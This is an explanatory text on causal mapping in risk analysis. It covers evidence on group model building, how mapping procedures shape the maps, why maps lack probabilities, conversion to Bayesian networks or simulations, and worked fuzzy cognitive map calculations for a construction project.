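McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues, in *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, compared 13 groups that drew a causal diagram with 13 that held an ordinary meeting. Each group had five business students, who played the managers of the Saturday Evening Post, an American magazine with falling profits. Each student had information specific to one department, so the group had to combine what its members knew. The case should have suited the method, because it contained a major feedback loop and the right policy was counterintuitive.

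A facilitator guided the diagram groups, and one of the students chaired each ordinary meeting. All groups had an hour. The researchers then ran each group's chosen policies through a simulation model of the magazine and asked the participants how well the meeting had gone. The diagram groups did not get significantly better results, and their members were not significantly more satisfied.

This result is only weak evidence against the method. The paper describes work in progress. With 13 groups on each side, a test like this would probably miss any improvement smaller than about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. The diagram groups also spent some of their hour learning the method. The study had only five facilitators, three with low experience and two with medium. Participants whose facilitator had medium experience were more satisfied and thought the discussion was more rational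 and cooperative, but their groups' decisions were not significantly better either.

A later experiment with the same magazine tried to isolate the diagram from the rest of the workshop. McCardle‐Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018), in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, compared four conditions:

- Participants received only the minutes of a meeting.
- Participants drew a causal loop diagram themselves.
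- Participants received a finished diagram.
- Participants received a finished diagram and all the information from every department.

The diagram did not affect how much importance people attached to the critical information, how well they understood the structure of the problem, or how confident they were. An earlier account of the research, *Potential benefits of using a causal loop diagram in group model building*, reports that the 93 participants were third-year business students who worked alone and imagined that they belonged to a group. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of having to defend an arrow to colleagues, which may be the most useful part of a workshop.

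A more favourable result was that understanding, confidence and the weight given to critical information tended to be positively correlated among the participants who drew their own diagram. In a real group, it would be useful if the people who understood least were also the least sure of themselves. But the correlation doesn't show that drawing the diagram caused this pattern, since more able students may simply have scored well on everything.

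### Agreement is not the same as accuracy

Reviews of group model building are more positive than these two experiments. *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), by Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom, identified 107 cases in the literature, though experiments were rare then. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987. They found some evidence that the method supports communication and consensus better than traditional facilitation, but no comparisons with other methods of structuring a messy problem. They wanted researchers to add more objective measures to their surveys.

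The agreement may also last. Scott (2017) writes in *Explaining how group model building supports enduring agreement* that recent evidence suggests group model building is useful for this. Most studies of learning from models test people within minutes or hours, but *Evaluating immediate and long-term impacts of qualitative group model building workshops* (Scott, Cavana and Cameron, 2013) assessed four groups before a three-hour workshop, straight afterwards and 12 months later.

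Agreement helps when several departments have to carry out a plan together, but it is weak evidence that the plan is right, because people can agree by giving in to a confident colleague or by compromising. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in a review of 32 studies published between 2010 and 2024. Five of the studies measured consensus or shared understanding, but none of those five also measured performance in a decision task. The reviewed studies therefore can't show whether groups that agree more make better decisions.

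In half of the 32 studies, people built a model rather than only using one. Only one of those 16 studies, the 2018 magazine experiment, measured decision performance. Of all 32, eight measured it, all in the laboratory. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the field has no evidence from real settings that working with a model improves decisions. A single person coded the studies, so some of these counts are open to argument, but the evidence is too sparse for that to matter much.

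No known controlled study has tested whether causal mapping helps people judge more accurately which risks will happen, how bad they will be and what they will set off. Researchers could test this by asking some groups to list risks and others to map them, having each group name its main risks and their expected knock-on effects, and checking a year later what had happened. The study would need many projects, because rare risks would mostly not occur in that time and good treatment would prevent some of the others.

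A quicker version could use finished projects. Each group would read a project's files up to the halfway point and predict what went wrong next. Nobody who had heard how the project ended could take part, or the study would mostly measure memory.

### Rating pairs or drawing freehand

A map depends partly on how the organiser collected it, which matters when comparing one group's map with another's. Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown (2004) compared two procedures in *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*. In pairwise rating, participants consider the factors two at a time and decide whether either influences the other. In freehand mapping, they draw whatever arrows come to mind. Pairwise rating produced more elaborate maps, but participants found it harder and less engaging, and thought it represented their views less well.

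*Comparative Causal Mapping and CMAP3 Software in Qualitative Studies* (Laukkanen, 2012) reports that the same people gave roughly five times as many links in pairwise rating as they did freehand. Participants in studies like this typically work with 10 to 12 factors, and 12 factors have 132 possible arrows. At that ratio, someone who drew 15 arrows freehand (about 11%) would give about 75 (57%) in pairwise rating.

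The two procedures would differ far more in feedback loops than in links, because the number of loops rises much faster than the number of links. If links were placed at random, five times as many would produce about 625 times as many loops of four risks.

Many of the extra links also seem to be wrong. Laukkanen describes his own research, still in progress at the time, in which pairwise rating produced more two-way links, many of which he considers spurious. He suggests that people may answer without thinking or have only vague ideas about the cause. On a risk map, every two-way link with a plus sign in each direction is a small vicious cycle, so a tired participant who keeps saying yes can create many of them.

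Freehand drawing has the opposite fault, because people leave out links they would accept if asked. Neither procedure gives the true number of links. Freehand still looks like the better default for a workshop, since people recognise their own thinking in the result, and Laukkanen found that it gave about the same density of links as semi-structured interviews (interviews with prepared topics but open answers). The group could then ask pairwise questions about only its eight most connected risks. Checking every pair in both directions would take 56 questions, and the facilitator could ask for an explanation of each yes.

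The starting material also affects which nodes appear. In one common procedure, participants choose their factors from a prepared list of about 50. Laukkanen found that interviews produced more factors than such a list, and different ones. An organisation that starts from its existing risk register may omit factors in the same way unless it also asks people what is missing from the register.

### Would a second group draw the same map?

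Researchers could test this directly by giving the same question to several groups of similar experts and comparing the maps. They could also ask one group to redraw its map a few weeks later without looking at the first. No test of either kind was found for maps of risks, though one may exist. The comparison in Thamesmead doesn't settle whether similar groups would draw the same map, because its two groups came from different organisations and had reason to see the problem differently.

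Pyrko and Dörfler, who use the method, hold that two people's maps of the same problem are inevitably different. They treat a group's map as a device for negotiating a consensus. On this view, a second group would negotiate differently and so draw a different map, and neither map would be faulty.

That is a reasonable defence as long as the map stays with the people who drew it. It is weaker if a company tells its board that staff shortages are its most potent risk. The board will take this as a finding about the company, and would want to know whether twelve other employees might have ranked a different risk first.

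A change between one group's first and second maps would be harder to interpret, because the group may have learned something between them. Laukkanen argues that people's beliefs are fairly stable and usually change gradually. If so, large differences after two weeks in which little happened would probably come from the mapping procedure rather than a change of mind. Researchers could check by showing participants the links they had dropped and asking whether they still believed them. If they still believed most of them, the second map would be incomplete.

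Analysts add another source of variation when they build a map from interviews, because they have to judge which statements mean the same thing. Laukkanen recommends checks such as having a second person code the material in parallel. Parallel coding tests whether two analysts agree about what the experts said, but not whether other experts would have given the same answers.

It is also hard to decide what counts as the same map. O'Neill and colleagues cite research in which different network measures gave inconsistent verdicts on the same maps. For instance, in the construction example, the maps with and without the finance manager's link look nearly identical because they differ by only one link in nine, but one has three vicious cycles and the other has one. For a risk map, the most useful comparison is probably between the few risks that each group would treat first.

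An organisation can run a small test of whether its map depends on who draws it. If it has twelve experts, it can split them at random into two groups for the first half of the workshop and have each group map the same question in a separate room. If both groups rank the same risks highest, the priorities probably don't depend much on who was in which group. If they don't, the facilitator can show each group the links that only the other one drew. The groups may accept nearly all of them, in which case they had thought of different things and the maps can be merged. Any links that one group rejects are real disagreements, and all the experts should discuss those together before the organisation acts on the map.

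## Why does the map give no probabilities?

A causal map gives no probabilities because the group records only that one risk may lead to another, without estimating how likely this is. Calculating the likelihood of a risk would require much more information from the group. An organisation that wants probabilities can turn the map into another kind of model, but this takes much more work, and specialists disagree about whether the resulting numbers can be trusted at all.

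### What an arrow leaves out

An arrow means that one event may lead to another, and "may" covers anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty. The arrow also doesn't show how large the effect is or how soon it comes. An arrow from a late supplier to a project delay looks the same whether the delay would last a day or a year.

Mappers leave these details out partly on purpose. Powell, Copestake and Remnant (2023), in *Causal mapping for evaluators*, point out that people express causal claims in countless ways, such as saying that something may have been necessary or that it had a surprisingly small effect. Most analysts record both claims as the same plain link, sometimes with a plus or minus sign. This loses information but makes it much easier to handle thousands of claims from many people.

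The statements are also too loose to have probabilities. "Staff make more errors" does not specify a measured variable, so when two people accept the same arrow, one may be thinking of five errors a month and the other of fifty. To give the statement a probability, the group would first have to define an event, such as "more than 20 faulty welds in a month". Causal Map's *Our approach is minimalist* (2026) argues that such definitions are often difficult to construct and do not fit the way people usually talk. If some people talk about poverty and others about unemployment, an analyst can reduce their statements to household income and employment status, but the firm considers that a massive abstraction.

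When a risk has two causes, the arrows also don't show whether both are needed or either is enough. Suppose one map has arrows to "the hospital loses power" from "the grid fails" and "the backup generator fails", and another has arrows to "the hospital closes" from "a flood" and "a fire". The maps have the same shape, but the hospital loses power only if both causes occur, while either a flood or a fire is enough to close it. If each of the four causes has a one-in-ten chance and they are all independent, the chance of losing power is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the chance of closing is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%.

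### Paths with opposite signs

Signs show the direction of an effect along each path, but often not the direction of the overall effect, because two paths between the same factors can have opposite signs. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its links, with plus counting as +1 and minus as −1. In the construction example, the direct link from overtime to delay is minus, while the path through errors and rework has three plus links, so its sign is plus.

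When paths between two risks conflict, the overall effect depends on amounts that are not on the map. If staff work 100 hours of overtime and their errors create 60 hours of rework, the project gains 40 hours. If the errors create 120 hours of rework, it loses 20. Counting the paths doesn't help, because one strong minus path can outweigh several weak plus paths. An analyst can read the overall direction from the map only if every path has the same sign. *Qualitative Systems Dynamics* (Smith, 2000) describes the qualitative analysis of similar diagrams as often "extremely vague", and conflicting paths are probably one reason.

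People also misread the signs on individual links. *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics* (Schaffernicht, 2007) defines a plus link as meaning that if the cause rises, the effect will be higher than it would otherwise have been, even if the effect doesn't rise. Similarly, a minus link from overtime to delay can be correct while the delay is still growing, as long as the delay would have grown faster without the overtime. Schaffernicht's business students found this definition very hard to get used to, and a tired workshop group may well find it just as hard.

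Some relationships don't have a single sign. Causal Map gives the example of temperature and crops. High temperatures cause crop failures, so a fall in temperature improves the harvest, but extreme cold also destroys crops. Overtime may be similar, since an extra hour a week probably causes few errors and an extra thirty could cause many.

### Don't the workshop ratings supply the numbers?

The Shetland participants rated their key risks from 0 to 100 for impact and also judged how probable they were. Both sets of judgments are opinions about single risks, and nobody calculated them through the links. The probability question asked which risks were most probable, so the answers are more useful for ranking risks than for estimating the chance of any one of them.

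Suppose a group put the chance of a late supplier at 80% and the chance of falling behind schedule at 30%. If its members also think that a late supplier delays the project nine times out of ten, the second figure should be at least 72%. This contradiction isn't visible on the map, because the map doesn't include the "nine times out of ten" estimate. And if the company finds a more reliable supplier, the 80% will fall, but the 30% will stay the same until somebody rates it again. In a probabilistic model, the estimates for the delay, the overtime and the cost would be updated as well.

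### Turning the map into a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network does carry changes through in this way. Nadkarni and Shenoy (2004) set out a procedure for building one from a causal map in *A Causal Mapping Approach to Constructing Bayesian Networks*. They tried it with a systems analyst who had advised an airline on whether to develop its own online ticketing system or use an outside provider's. A two-hour interview led to a map with 23 variables, which they had to repair before they could add probabilities.

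One problem was the missing arrows. On a causal map, a missing arrow may mean only that nobody mentioned the link. In a Bayesian network it has a definite meaning: anyone who knows a variable's direct causes learns nothing more about it from the variables further upstream. The researchers therefore gave the analyst a questionnaire about pairs of variables, and her answers added five links. (A map of 23 variables has 253 pairs.)

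Some arrows also pointed the wrong way, because people often reason from evidence back to its cause. A dent suggests that a car has been in an accident, but the dent did not cause the accident. The analyst's map had an arrow from labour cost to staff skills for much the same reason, and the researchers reversed it.

The loops were a more serious obstacle, since a Bayesian network can't contain any. Nadkarni and Shenoy explain that some loops are mistakes, while others describe a process that unfolds over time. An analyst can remove the second kind by splitting a variable into an earlier and a later version. In the construction example, being behind schedule in March leads to overtime, then errors, then rework, and then being behind schedule in April. No arrow returns to March, so the model still describes the process but has no loop. Splitting variables makes the model much larger, though,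 and tracking six risks month by month for a year takes 72 nodes.

The quicker solution is to delete a link. Deleting the link from delay to overtime would break both loops in the example, but it would also remove the vicious cycle, one of the main things the group learned from the map. In the airline case, the researchers limited every variable to the period before the decision and dropped two circular relationships.

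The expert then has to give each node a probability for every combination of its direct causes. If a late supplier is the only possible cause of a delay, that means two numbers, the chance of a delay if the supplier is late and the chance if it isn't. Each further yes-or-no cause doubles the number of combinations, so a yes-or-no node with five such causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. The questions also become very strange. Few people have any idea how likely a delay is if the supplier is late, the drawings are wrong and the crane has broken down, but the weather is good and nobody is ill.

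A shortcut called noisy-OR assumes that each cause has a separate chance of producing the effect. Suppose a late supplier alone would cause a delay 50% of the time, and rework alone 40% of the time. If both occur, the chance that neither causes a delay is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the chance of a delay is 70%. For five causes, the analyst then needs only five numbers, plus perhaps a sixth for anything not on the map. The shortcut would give badly wrong answers for the hospital's power supply, where both failures have to happen together. A related rule, noisy-AND, covers such cases. Nadkarni and Shenoy asked the analyst which kind of relationship applied.

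In one test scenario, with a favourable labour market and an application that was new to the airline, the probability that in-house development was highly feasible rose from 0.55 to 0.85, but the probability of choosing it rose only from 0.49 to 0.54. These figures describe the beliefs of one analyst with two years' experience. She gave the probabilities on a scale from 0 to 10, helped to define the scenarios and checked the results. The exercise therefore tested whether the network reproduced her reasoning, not whether the airline would have been better off building the system itself.

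The conversion would be harder for a group. Osoba and Kosko (2019) note in *Beyond DAGs* that merging several experts' loop-free networks tends to create loops, because some experts draw opposing arrows and others add links that close a circle. Osoba and Kosko prefer fuzzy maps, which keep the loops, but acknowledge that fuzzy maps, unlike Bayesian networks, do not give precise probabilities.

### Simulating the map over time

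The other main approach is system dynamics, which simulates how quantities build up and drain away over time. The modeller turns the map into stocks, such as the hours of work outstanding, and flows, such as the hours of work that staff complete each week, then connects them with equations. A simulation can keep every loop in the map and can also settle the question about overtime.

Suppose the construction project is 100 hours behind. Staff work up to 40 hours of overtime a week to catch up, and the resulting rework appears two weeks later. The table shows how far behind the project is if each hour of overtime creates half an hour of rework, and if it creates an hour and a quarter.

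| End of week | Hours behind (0.5 hours of rework) | Hours behind (1.25 hours of rework) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 |

Both projects have the same causal map, and for two weeks they are identical, so a manager would reasonably conclude that overtime works. Then the first project catches up, while the second falls further behind every week.

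This simulation still contains no probabilities. To get them, a modeller would run it thousands of times with different values for the uncertain quantities and count how often the project finished late. The answer would depend on the range of values somebody chose.

Software can't simply convert the map into a simulation either, because the two-week lag and the rework figures have to come from outside the map. Causal mapping software has long let people draw and label links, but *Qualitative v Quantitative Modelling*, a 1998 conference paper, reported that nobody had yet found a way to convert a causal loop diagram directly into a simulation. Smith proposed adding enough detail to the diagrams to simulate them directly. In *An Agent-Based Collaborative Approach to Graphing Causal Maps for Situation Formulation*, Druckenmiller and Acar (2009) describe a prototype they built for managers to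 use without an expert modeller. They complain that ordinary simulation tools demand too much mental effort and often produce models that fit the designer's idea of the problem instead of the manager's.

### What Shetland did instead

The Shetland researchers also needed numbers, but they used neither method. Howick and colleagues report that they first planned to model the reliability of the new technology. The company then became more interested in the design of the replacement power station, so the researchers built a decision tree to compare options for its capacity, design and location.

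Many of the uncertainties in the tree came from the risk workshops. The researchers turned them into measurable variables in interviews with managers, and a few company experts then estimated the probabilities. The maps therefore supplied topics and background but not the tree's structure or numbers, which came from later work.

The two halves of the project never fitted together well. Different researchers led them, and the team had not planned in detail how one would inform the other. The company's first project manager said the "disjoint between the two stages" was his biggest disappointment. His successor called the decision tree "a critical piece of work", and it contributed a lot to the cost-benefit analysis that the regulator required. The company planned to use each method again but gave no sign that it would combine them.

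### Is the lack of probabilities a defect?

The lack of probabilities is clearly a limitation for a regulator who wants to weigh costs and benefits. Without likelihoods, nobody can rank risks by expected harm, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A one-in-ten chance of losing 1 million has an expected cost of 100,000, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 200 million has one of 200,000. Someone reading a causal map might rank the first risk higher because it has more arrows. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat causal mapping as only half of risk modelling and want it tightly integrated with estimates of likelihood.

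Specialists in system dynamics have argued about a similar question since the early 1980s, according to the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*. Coyle, the best-known sceptic about numbers, was himself a specialist in the field. His *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics* examined a quantified model that had little to do with the real problem, and argued that qualitative models can lead to policy insights by themselves. He later asked whether some situations are so uncertain that a simulation can't add anything to a map. Homer and Oliva's *Maps and models in system dynamics* (2001) replied that simulation nearly always adds value.

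The overtime example favours Homer and Oliva. Even if nobody knows how much rework an hour of overtime creates, a few runs of the simulation show that overtime stops working once each hour of it creates an hour of rework. The company then only has to find out whether its own figure is above or below that level, and its records from earlier projects may be good enough. Coyle's worry still applies if the equations leave out something important, such as experienced staff resigning because of the long hours.

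Numbers for events that have never happened are much harder to defend, because there are no records to check them against. Uncertainty also compounds along a chain. If each of four links has a probability between 30% and 70%, the whole chain has a probability between 0.8% and 24%. An analyst who takes the midpoint of each range will report about 6%, which sounds far more certain than it is. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this kind of objection to forecasts of human extinction. On this view, an invented probability is worse than none, because people tend to trust a number more than a verbal judgement, since most probabilities they meet come from some grounded method.

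That is a good argument against single figures, but leaving out numbers doesn't avoid the judgement. An organisation that spends its budget on one risk instead of another has already weighed them, and its estimate is easier to challenge if it is stated.

Probabilities without a map can mislead as well. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. Catastrophic harm meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all came from the same chain of events, it could be as low as 10%. Readers can't tell from the separate estimates which figure is closer to the truth, but a map of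 how the risks cause one another would at least help them think about it.

A reasonable compromise is to use rough numbers only for the part of the map that a decision depends on. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) partly do this in their framework for assessing AI risks, in which assessors estimate likelihood and severity in bands. A group can also work backwards from the decision. If a second supplier would cost 100,000 and a delay would cost 2 million, the second supplier is worth paying for if it cuts the chance of a delay by more than five percentage points. Members might estimate the reduction at anywhere between 10 and 40 points and still agree on what to do.

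## How does fuzzy causal mapping put numbers on the links?

The weights on a fuzzy causal map usually run from −1 to 1, and software uses them to calculate how a change in one risk would affect the others. Bart Kosko, an American engineer, proposed the technique in his 1986 paper *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, building on Axelrod's maps of politicians' reasoning. Osoba and Kosko recount that the first published example came from a newspaper editorial by Henry Kissinger about peace in the Middle East. The map's nodes included Islamic fundamentalism and the strength of the Lebanese government.

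"Fuzzy" is a technical term for things that come in degrees. In the forecast "a 20% chance of light rain", 20% is a probability, while "light" is fuzzy because rain can be more or less light. On a fuzzy causal map, both the links and the nodes have degrees. For example, a project can be slightly or severely behind schedule. A weight of 0.6 on the link from a late supplier to a delay means that a late supplier has a fairly strong effect on the schedule, not that it delays the project six times out of ten.

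### From words to weights

Experts can state the weights directly as numbers, but many find this hard. According to Osoba and Kosko, even the same expert may give a different number on another day, and experts agree much more readily on the sign of a link than on its strength. One solution is to ask only for −1, 0 or 1 and let the averaging produce the fractions. If six out of ten experts draw a plus link from overtime to errors and the other four draw none, the combined weight is 0.6. (Ten experts who all thought the effect was moderate could produce the same figure.)

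Another common solution is to ask experts to rate each link in words. Mkhitaryan, Giabbanelli and colleagues (2021) describe in *FCMpy* how their free software turns these words into numbers. Each word covers a range of weights, drawn as a triangle whose peak is the weight that fits the word best. "High", for example, runs from 0.5 to 1 and peaks at 0.75. The software shrinks or cuts each triangle according to the share of experts who chose that word, then merges the triangles into one shape. The link's weight is usually the shape's centre of gravity, the point along the scale where it would balance.

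Suppose three of five experts call the effect of overtime on errors "medium", with a triangle from 0.25 to 0.75, and two call it "high". The triangles are the same size, so if the analyst merges them by adding them, the centre of gravity is just the average of the five peaks, (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.75) / 5 = 0.6.

The centre-of-gravity method gives stranger results at the ends of the scale. "Very high" runs from 0.75 to 1 and peaks at 1, so its shape is half a triangle, with its centre of gravity at about 0.92. That is the weight the link gets even if every expert chooses "very high". An organisation that wants to allow a weight of 1 has to let its experts enter it as a number.

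Mkhitaryan and colleagues also measure how much the experts disagree about a link, using entropy, which is 0 if everyone chooses the same word and 1 if they split evenly between two words. But entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the words are, so an even split between "high" and "very high" scores 1, as does one between "strongly increases" and "strongly decreases". The second disagreement matters far more, because the wrong sign turns a vicious cycle into a balancing loop. The software separately lists the links whose sign is in dispute, and a facilitator should probably look at that list first.

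### Combining several experts' maps

The weights on a map fit in a matrix, a table with a row for each cause and a column for each effect. To combine several experts' maps, an analyst averages the matrices cell by cell, and can let some experts count for more than others. For example, Osoba and Kosko combine two maps of the causes of blood clots. They treat the first expert as twice as credible as the second, so each combined weight is two-thirds of the first expert's figure plus one-third of the second's.

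Experts rarely name exactly the same factors. If one expert left out a factor, the analyst adds it to that expert's matrix with zeros in its row and column. In the blood-clot example, the second expert left out a clotting factor, so a link to that factor weighted 0.9 on the first expert's map would be weighted only 0.6 on the combined map. Adding zeros treats an omission as a judgement that there is no effect. It seems better to average each link over the people who considered it, which means asking everyone about links that only some drew.

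Averaging also hides conflicts. If one expert gives a link 0.6 and another gives it −0.6, the average is 0, the same as if neither had drawn it. Kosko's 1986 paper avoids this by giving each node an opposite, such as "government instability" for "government stability". A link that decreases one then becomes a link that increases the other, so all the weights are positive and cannot cancel. But this doubles the number of nodes, which is a serious drawback when a group's map is already hard to read.

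Analysts disagree about what to do with an answer that is far from all the others. Stylios and Groumpos (2004), in *Modeling Complex Systems Using Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, discard it. In their example, three of five experts call an influence strongly positive, one moderately positive and one moderately negative. The weight is 0.45 with all five answers, but rises to 0.688 when the negative answer is discarded because it doesn't overlap with any of the others. (The figures match peaks of 0.75, 0.5 and −0.5, since (3 × 0.75 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 5 = 0.45 and (3 × 0.75 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.6875.) The dissenter also loses 5% of their credibility for later links. After ten such answers, they would count for about 60% as much as a colleague who had never dissented.

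Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, do almost the opposite. They borrow the legal idea that evidence is relevant if it could change the answer to a question that matters. For each question, they first combine all the maps, then adjust each expert's map in the light of the others and compare its prediction with that of the combined map. Experts whose predictions differ most get more weight. In one test, an expert who started with half the total weight ended up with 8% to 13%, depending on the question. The researchers simulated the test's seven experts by randomly altering a map of the causes of strokes, so the test can't show whether the method would favour insight or error in a real group.

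Stylios and Groumpos built their example for a heat exchanger, where several operators watch the same machine and an odd answer is quite likely to be a mistake. A risk workshop is different because organisers invite people from several departments so that somebody will know something the others don't. An engineer who insists that overtime reduces delay, when everyone else says it increases delay, may be thinking of the hours gained while the others are thinking of the rework. The facilitator can find this out by asking, though not from either formula, and the map should then have both paths.

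Consulting more experts should generally help. Osoba and Kosko point out that if the people consulted are roughly a random sample of all experts, the average moves closer to the view of that whole population as more are consulted. A dozen colleagues who have worked on the same projects are not a random sample, and averaging cannot remove a mistake they all make.

### The update rule

Each node has an activation, a number for how strongly the risk is present. At each step, the computer updates all the nodes at once. For each node, it multiplies the current activation of every direct cause by the weight of the link from that cause, adds up the results, and puts the total through a squashing function f:

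`new x_i = f( sum over j of w_ji × x_j )`

Here x_i is the activation of node i, and w_ji is the weight of the link from node j to node i. The computer then repeats the step with the new activations.

The squashing function keeps every activation within fixed bounds. Without one, strong vicious cycles could push the activations up without limit. Mkhitaryan and colleagues offer four functions, which give quite different results for the same total:

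| Squashing function | Possible activations | Total of −0.6 | Total of 0 | Total of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic tangent (tanh) | −1 to 1 | −0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^−x) | 0 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Bivalent | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trivalent | −1, 0 or 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Stylios and Groumpos base the choice between tanh and the sigmoid on how the group has worded its nodes. Tanh is suitable if a negative value makes sense, such as when a project is ahead of schedule. If the group has separate nodes for "ahead of schedule" and "behind schedule", each needs only the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid awkwardly gives a node with no active causes a value of 0.5 instead of 0. Mkhitaryan and colleagues include a rescaled rule that treats 0.5 as neutral, so a node with that value has no effect on other nodes.

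In Kosko's original rule, a node's new activation depends only on its causes. Stylios and Groumpos also add part of the node's previous activation to the total before squashing, which makes activations change more smoothly. Experts choose how much to add for each node, from none of the previous value to all of it. Including the previous value seems more appropriate for something that persists until somebody deals with it, like a backlog of work, than for a brief event.

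### Running the construction example

The construction project has six risks: a late supplier (A), a delay (B), overtime (C), errors (D), rework (E) and a cost overrun (F). Suppose the group gives its eight links these weights:

| Link | Weight |
|---|---|
| A to B: a late supplier delays the project | 0.6 |
| B to C: delay leads to overtime | 0.8 |
| C to B: overtime reduces the delay | −0.5 |
| C to D: overtime leads to errors | 0.6 |
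| D to E: errors lead to rework | 0.7 |
| E to B: rework adds to the delay | 0.5 |
| C to F: overtime costs money | 0.4 |
| E to F: rework costs money | 0.6 |

To find out what a late supplier would do, the analyst holds A at 1, starts the other risks at 0 and applies the rule repeatedly. With tanh and no memory, the activations are:

| Step | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
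| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Final | 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

At step 1, only the delay has an active cause. Its total is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and tanh(0.6) is 0.54. At step 2, the delay activates overtime. The total for overtime is 0.8 × 0.54 = 0.43, and tanh(0.43) is 0.41. The delay stays at 0.54 because the rule uses the activations from the previous step, when there was no overtime yet.

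At step 3, the overtime begins to reduce the delay, whose total is now 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.40, giving an activation of 0.38. It also begins to cause errors (0.6 × 0.41 = 0.24) and extra cost (0.4 × 0.41 = 0.16), and tanh barely changes numbers this small. Rework appears at step 4 and starts adding to the delay at step 5. The activations then swing up and down by smaller and smaller amounts. From step 10 onwards, they are all within 0.01 of their final values.

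Those final values are easy to check, since another step should leave them unchanged. For the delay, the total is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.495, and tanh(0.495) is 0.46.

Memory would change the run from the second step onward. If the delay node kept all of its previous activation, its total at that step would be 0.54 + 0.6 = 1.14 instead of 0.6, and its activation would be 0.81 instead of 0.54.

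### What if the company banned overtime?

To test a policy, the analyst holds a second node at a set level throughout the run. Osoba and Kosko call this clamping. Holding C at 0 represents a ban on overtime, and holding D at 0 represents an inspection system that catches every mistake before it does harm. The supplier is still late in all three runs below.

| Policy | Delay (B) | Overtime (C) | Errors (D) | Rework (E) | Cost overrun (F) |
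|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| No overtime | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No errors | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

With these weights, banning overtime raises the delay from 0.46 to 0.54, so overtime helps the schedule overall. Its direct effect on the delay has a weight of −0.5, while the indirect path through errors and rework has a combined weight of about 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21. If the group thought the direct effect was weaker than about −0.2, overtime would increase the delay overall.

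The ban also seems to remove the cost overrun completely, but the group should be suspicious of this result. Every route to higher costs on this map runs through overtime, so without overtime costs cannot rise, however late the project is. A real contract might well include a penalty for lateness, and the run helps the group notice this missing link, which is easy to overlook on the drawing.

Preventing errors reduces both the delay and the cost, so on this map it is the better policy for a company that cares about both. It also fits the earlier suggestion to weaken the link from overtime to errors rather than stop the overtime. But the activations have no units, so they can't show how many weeks or how much money the company would save.

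### Runs that never settle

The construction example ends at a fixed point, a set of activations that the rule no longer changes. Other maps end in a limit cycle, in which the same sequence of states repeats forever. Osoba and Kosko illustrate this with a five-node map of dolphins and a shark. Each node is either on or off, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1.

If a shark appears briefly, the dolphins cluster together and flee. At the next step they are tired, and then they rest. Resting dolphins attract a shark, so the sequence repeats every four steps. If the analyst keeps the shark node on, as if the shark were chasing the dolphins, the map falls into a different cycle of three steps. The dolphins are tired in the first step, clustered in the second, and clustered, tired and fleeing in the third, and the node for resting never switches on.

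A map with on-off nodes always ends in a fixed point or a limit cycle if the computer updates all the nodes together. Five nodes, for example, have only 2⁵ = 32 possible states, so the map must return to an earlier state within 32 steps and then repeat itself. Maps with graded activations can keep changing without ever repeating exactly, which Adigun and colleagues call a chaotic attractor.

The end state can also depend on the starting state. One of Adigun and colleagues' altered stroke maps had two fixed points and a five-step cycle, and the starting activations determined which one it reached. An analyst who tries only one starting point may miss the others.

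Software usually stops a run when the activations change by less than a small threshold from one step to the next. A run in a limit cycle may never meet this condition, so the software also stops after a maximum number of steps. The analyst needs to check which condition ended the run. If it was the step limit, the final activations may come from an arbitrary point in a cycle, and a different step limit would have given a different answer.

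### What do emergency responders think turns a hazard into a disaster?

In *How Hazards Turn Into Disasters*, Bhattacharyya, Aydin and Comes (2026) used the technique with experts to study why some floods, storms and earthquakes become disasters. In May and June 2024, they surveyed disaster responders, emergency managers and infrastructure providers online. Of the 177 responses, 104 were complete enough to use. About 63% of these respondents had more than five years' experience, and the group as a whole had worked in 180 countries.

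The map had ten factors, such as unsafe buildings and the level of preparedness, and two outcomes, the number of people affected and the economic losses. Each respondent chose the five factors they considered most important. They rated how each of the ten factors affects the two outcomes, and how the five they chose affect one another. Each rating was one of seven answers, from "strongly decreases" to "strongly increases", which the researchers turned into weights by the centre-of-gravity method.

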